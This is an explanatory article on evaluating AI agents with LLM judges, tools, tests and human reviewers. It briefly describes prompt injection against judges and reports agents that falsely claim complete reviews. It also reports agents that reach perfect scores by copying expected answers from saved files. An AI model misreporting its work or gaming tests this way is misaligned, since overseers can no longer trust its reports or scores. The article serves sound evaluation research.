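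The loop can supply missing evidence, but it can't clarify a vague instruction. If the shop had written "refund the affected customers", no query could settle whether that included a customer who had already returned her kettle. A language model still interprets the results, so it can misread them or give too much weight to the agent's confident tone. If the shop doesn't log identity checks, the judge can't tell from the payment records whether the agent skipped one.

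Tools also bring new risks. You et al. warn that judges that can access outside systems are exposed to prompt injection, in which text the judge reads contains instructions meant to manipulate it. For example, a customer's message in the database could include the sentence "this refund is correct". A judge with permission to change records could also alter the state it is supposed to assess. Each extra check takes time and money, although on DevAI the tool-using judge cost hardly more than the ordinary one.

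### The same models with and without tools

*AJ-Bench*, published in April 2026, contains 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs. In some runs, a research system searched the web, and the judge could open web pages. In the others, an agent changed files or a database, or worked in PowerPoint, Word or Excel. For these, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the end state, which the judge could then inspect.

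One search task was to find films that opened on the same day in China and the United States. The judge opened the box-office and encyclopedia pages that the answer cited and confirmed the date for one film. In a PowerPoint task, the agent had to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The judge looked up the picture's position at the start and end of the task and compared it with the centre of the slide.

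The main measure is F1, which combines the share of passed runs that had really succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge passed. For searches, the judge assesses single items in the answer instead of whole runs. The table gives each model's F1 without and with tools. The second column gives the score of a judge that passes everything, calculated from the published error rates.

| Type of task | Passing everything | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
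|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web searches | 64 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web searches | 80 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 62 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Databases | 64 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 67 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Word | 67 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Excel | 67 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Average | 67 | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Both models improved on every type of task. But F1 is generous to a judge that says yes to everything. Such a judge scores 67, higher than nine of the 13 models tested without tools. Recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for that judge, rose with tools from an average of 21 points to 45 for GPT-5-mini and from 29 to 50 for DeepSeek. Tools therefore helped, and the improvement looks proportionally larger on this measure than on F1.

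*AJ-Bench* also concludes that weaker models with tools consistently beat the best models without them, but its results support this only for DeepSeek. With tools, DeepSeek scored 77.3 and GPT-5-mini scored 72.4, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them. A developer who can't give a judge access to the agent's environment may get much of the same benefit from a stronger model.

Tools helped judges most with PowerPoint and least with databases, probably because some run records already contain more evidence than others. In the published PowerPoint example, the record consists mainly of mouse clicks at screen coordinates, which reveal little about what is on the slide. The record in the published file example includes the text the agent wrote to the file, so a judge without tools has more evidence.

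The size of these gains is uncertain. The tests covered only 42 PowerPoint runs and 24 Word runs, and the published intervals reflect three repeats on the same runs, so they don't include variation between tasks. A majority vote of six language models determined the labels for the broad searches, so those scores partly measure agreement with other models.

### What the judges did with the evidence

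With tools, DeepSeek still passed 57% of the failed database runs and 49% of the failed file runs. It had passed 50% of the failed file runs without tools, so its higher F1 on file runs came almost entirely from rejecting fewer successful runs (9% instead of 30%). On the deep searches, tools increased the share of wrong items it accepted from 21% to 36%.

The team found that 78% to 100% of DeepSeek's errors as a judge, depending on the type of task, came from misreading what a tool returned or reasoning wrongly from the right evidence. The rest came from failing to use a tool or using the wrong one.

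In two runs, more evidence wouldn't have helped the judge. In the first, the agent had to fix a bug in a program, where a neural network layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512, but it changed something else. The judge read the whole file but spent its effort analysing the agent's change and never checked the size of the faulty layer. In the second, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge confirmed this and noted that a strict reading of the task required moving every copy, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's reading defensible.

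DeepSeek's scores rose as its turn limit increased, with the largest gains at low limits. More reasoning had less effect. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek scored about the same with reasoning on (77.1) as off (77.3).

Tools didn't help in every set-up. The team tested four more models on three types of task, and 11 of the 12 scores rose with tools, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. The team also tried ReAct, a version of the loop that requires the judge to write out its reasoning before every action. With ReAct, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 on broad searches, nearly 10 points lower than without tools.

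### Why tools add little when the judge compares two texts

You et al. compared five judges that meet their definition with three reasoning judges that don't, on three tests in which the judge picks the better of two answers. All eight used fairly small models. RM-Bench, the only test not discussed so far, measures whether a judge notices subtle mistakes when the answers vary in style.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
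|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, which can run code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| The four others that carry out checks | 52.0–87.6 | 50.2–66.9 | 44.8–51.9 |
| Three reasoning judges without such checks | 80.1–86.0 | 70.4–73.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

TIR-Judge led clearly on RM-Bench, but two of the reasoning judges slightly outscored it on JudgeBench. The other four judges did worse than every reasoning judge on both benchmarks. You et al. conclude that the checks do not give a consistent advantage.

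The argument from missing evidence predicts this. Both answers are already in the prompt, and for a logic puzzle or a proof the judge mostly needs to reason well about them. A tool can still help if running a program or looking up a fact settles the question. In *AJ-Bench*, by contrast, the judge often needed information from a file or a slide.

This comparison is weaker evidence than *AJ-Bench*, however, because the judges use different underlying models and training. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge beat the best reasoning judge by 12 points on code, where running programs should help, but also by 11 points on ordinary chat, where doing so should hardly matter, so some of its lead probably comes from its training.

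### What software tests and human reviewers miss

For software, the usual alternative to a judge is a set of tests. Tests are easy to repeat, and a confident report doesn't affect their results, but they check only what the people who wrote them thought of. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks that relies on tests, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they require details missing from the task description, and others check so little that an incomplete program passes.

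The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% pass rate must come from broken tasks.

The audit used judges that could run tools. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and agents examined each one with access to the project's files and the ability to run its tests. A researcher then made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

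Code can also pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written each fix. The tests had passed 265 of the fixes. The maintainers rejected some fixes because of their style, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't solve the reported problem.

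The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the approval rates for AI fixes by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that reviewers turn down good AI fixes as often as good human ones.

The result doesn't establish a limit on what the models can do. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study gives little reason to think these tests were too strict. Maintainers checked 31 of the failed fixes, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue.

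Human approval doesn't guarantee that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster and that people had accepted. Of the 30 changes the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had achieved anything. Neither a human reviewer nor an LLM judge can confirm a speedup just by reading the change, so someone has to time the program.

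Rejection doesn't prove that a change is faulty either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found clear signs of a technical failure in 126 of 353 rejected changes by coding agents. Another 110 were rejected for other reasons, such as duplicating someone else's work, and there was too little evidence to tell why the remaining 117 were rejected. An evaluator who used all 353 as examples of bad code would penalize a judge for recognizing the good ones.

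### Checking the end state or the procedure

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared an LLM judge with task-specific programs that inspect the end state directly, using 120 runs by agents that operate a computer. For each criterion, the judge picked the steps most likely to matter, looked at the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. The judge reached the same verdict as human annotators on 95 runs, while the programs did so on 113.

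The gap was smaller for single checklist items, where the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Each run has several items, and a mistake on one can make the whole verdict wrong. The judge also worked from screenshots, while the programs could read the application's state. In some tasks, the decisive text had scrolled out of the terminal window, so the screenshots didn't show it.

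An end-state check doesn't show how the agent reached that state. Whoever writes the check also has to anticipate every acceptable result, and the official programs in *AgentRewardBench* often left some out.

Rules about procedure apply to the record of steps. In the refund-desk experiment from *trajectory-judge*, they caught the skipped eligibility checks but not the invented promises. These rules suit exact requirements, such as "verify the customer before paying", but are harder to write for questions of meaning.

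*AgentLTL* (2026) tried to express one such question as a rule, which used the record of each run to check whether the agent's answer was grounded in what it had found. An LLM judge read the same records and decided whether they supported every factual claim in the answer. Over 1,917 runs, the rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6%, but because both rejected most answers, much of that agreement could be due to chance, and kappa was only 0.09.

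More than half of the answers the judge accepted failed the rule, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that an answer must satisfy the rule, but not only the rule, for the judge to accept it. If every accepted answer had satisfied the rule, the judge and the rule would have disagreed on 14.5% of answers (20.9 − 6.4). They disagreed on 22.4%, so the judge must have accepted some answers that failed the rule, about 4% of all answers. The rule and the judge apparently measured rather different things, and the comparison doesn't show which was right more often.

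### Programs that measure, models that interpret

A program can establish which files an agent opened, but not whether the claim "I reviewed the whole repository" honestly describes what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore separated these two tasks in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. A program then checked the tool results and listed a file as read if at least one line unique to that file had appeared.

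The LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received only this list and the agent's report. If some files were missing, it decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. The judge didn't have to search a long transcript or trust the agent's account of its own work, so its task was much easier than the one the judges failed in Advani's study of false success.

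In 67.9% of 1,140 runs by 12 models, the agent left at least one file unread. Its report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5%. The 67.9% figure comes from the program alone, but the other percentages also depend on how well the judge interpreted the reports.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files to find out whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. A second judge, given a written list of the planted defects, decided whether each report identified them.

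The program's definition of reading is deliberately lenient, so the judge can't detect a superficial review. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. The rates also may not apply to other tasks or models. They come from only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues designed to demand thorough work and refined mainly by testing Claude Opus.

A similar division is possible for code quality, one of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes that passed their tests. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), a judge without tools scores a change from 0 to 2 on clarity, design and how well it fits the project. A 0 means a problem serious enough to block the change. The judge's instructions separate these scores from whether the change works, and include a warning that reading code doesn't prove how it runs.

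### When a system learns from its judge

The division matters more when a judge's score guides further changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In an early version, the rewriting model was editing the instructions for a judge of code quality and replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s were slightly closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement.

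Wahi now requires every change to pass both a set of mechanical checks and an LLM judge. For example, the new instructions must still produce output in the right format, and they mustn't tell the agent to read files. The system also reverses any change that lowers the measured pass rate.

Another mechanical safeguard came from an accident. One test case wrongly required the agent to report a full stop as a serious contract violation. No agent could pass it without cheating, but some scored 47 out of 47 by copying the expected answers from saved files they had found. Without access to those files, the score fell to 68%. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

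The evidence that these safeguards work is limited. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of changes, but these include the placeholder incident, which Wahi says a person discovered after the automatic selection had let it through. The test sets contained only 9 to 100 cases. An experiment on improving the code-quality judge used 54 code directories. People had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the rest. With four rewritten rubrics, the judge exactly matched 23 to 25 of the 54 reference scores. Making it explain itself before scoring raised this to 28, which is consistent with Soumik's results but is a gain of only a few directories.

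Some failures can't be fixed mechanically. In one contract, the agent correctly reported an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting a stray semicolon. Someone has to decide that the term matters more than the semicolon, and Wahi lists this problem as unsolved.

### Matching the evaluator to the question

An agent's own report that it has finished is poor evidence that it solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results for four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work for every task but solved only 44% of them. Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can carry out each kind of check. The table applies this principle to the kinds of questions evaluators ask about agents.

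| Question | Evidence needed | Suitable evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply clear and polite? | The conversation | Fixed-context judge with a rubric, compared with human ratings |
| Does a short answer match the known one? | The reference answer | Code if the wording is fixed, otherwise a fixed-context judge |
| Did the customer get the $80? | The payment records | Program that checks the end state |
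| Did the agent verify the customer before paying? | The record of tool calls | Program that applies the rule |
| Did the agent describe its work truthfully? | Its report and a computed list of what it did | Program for the list, LLM judge for the comparison |
| Does a cited source support the claim? | The source itself | Tool-using judge that can open it |
| Does the program give the right results? | Its output in many cases | Tests that are known to reject faulty versions |
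| Does the application work for a user? | The running application and its code | Tool-using judge, with people checking its test cases |
| Did the change make the program faster? | Timings before and after | Program that measures both versions |
| Is the code easy to maintain? | The change and the surrounding project | LLM judge for a first opinion, maintainer for the decision |
| Which step caused the failure? | The full record and repeated runs from the suspected step | LLM judge to suggest steps, reruns to test them |
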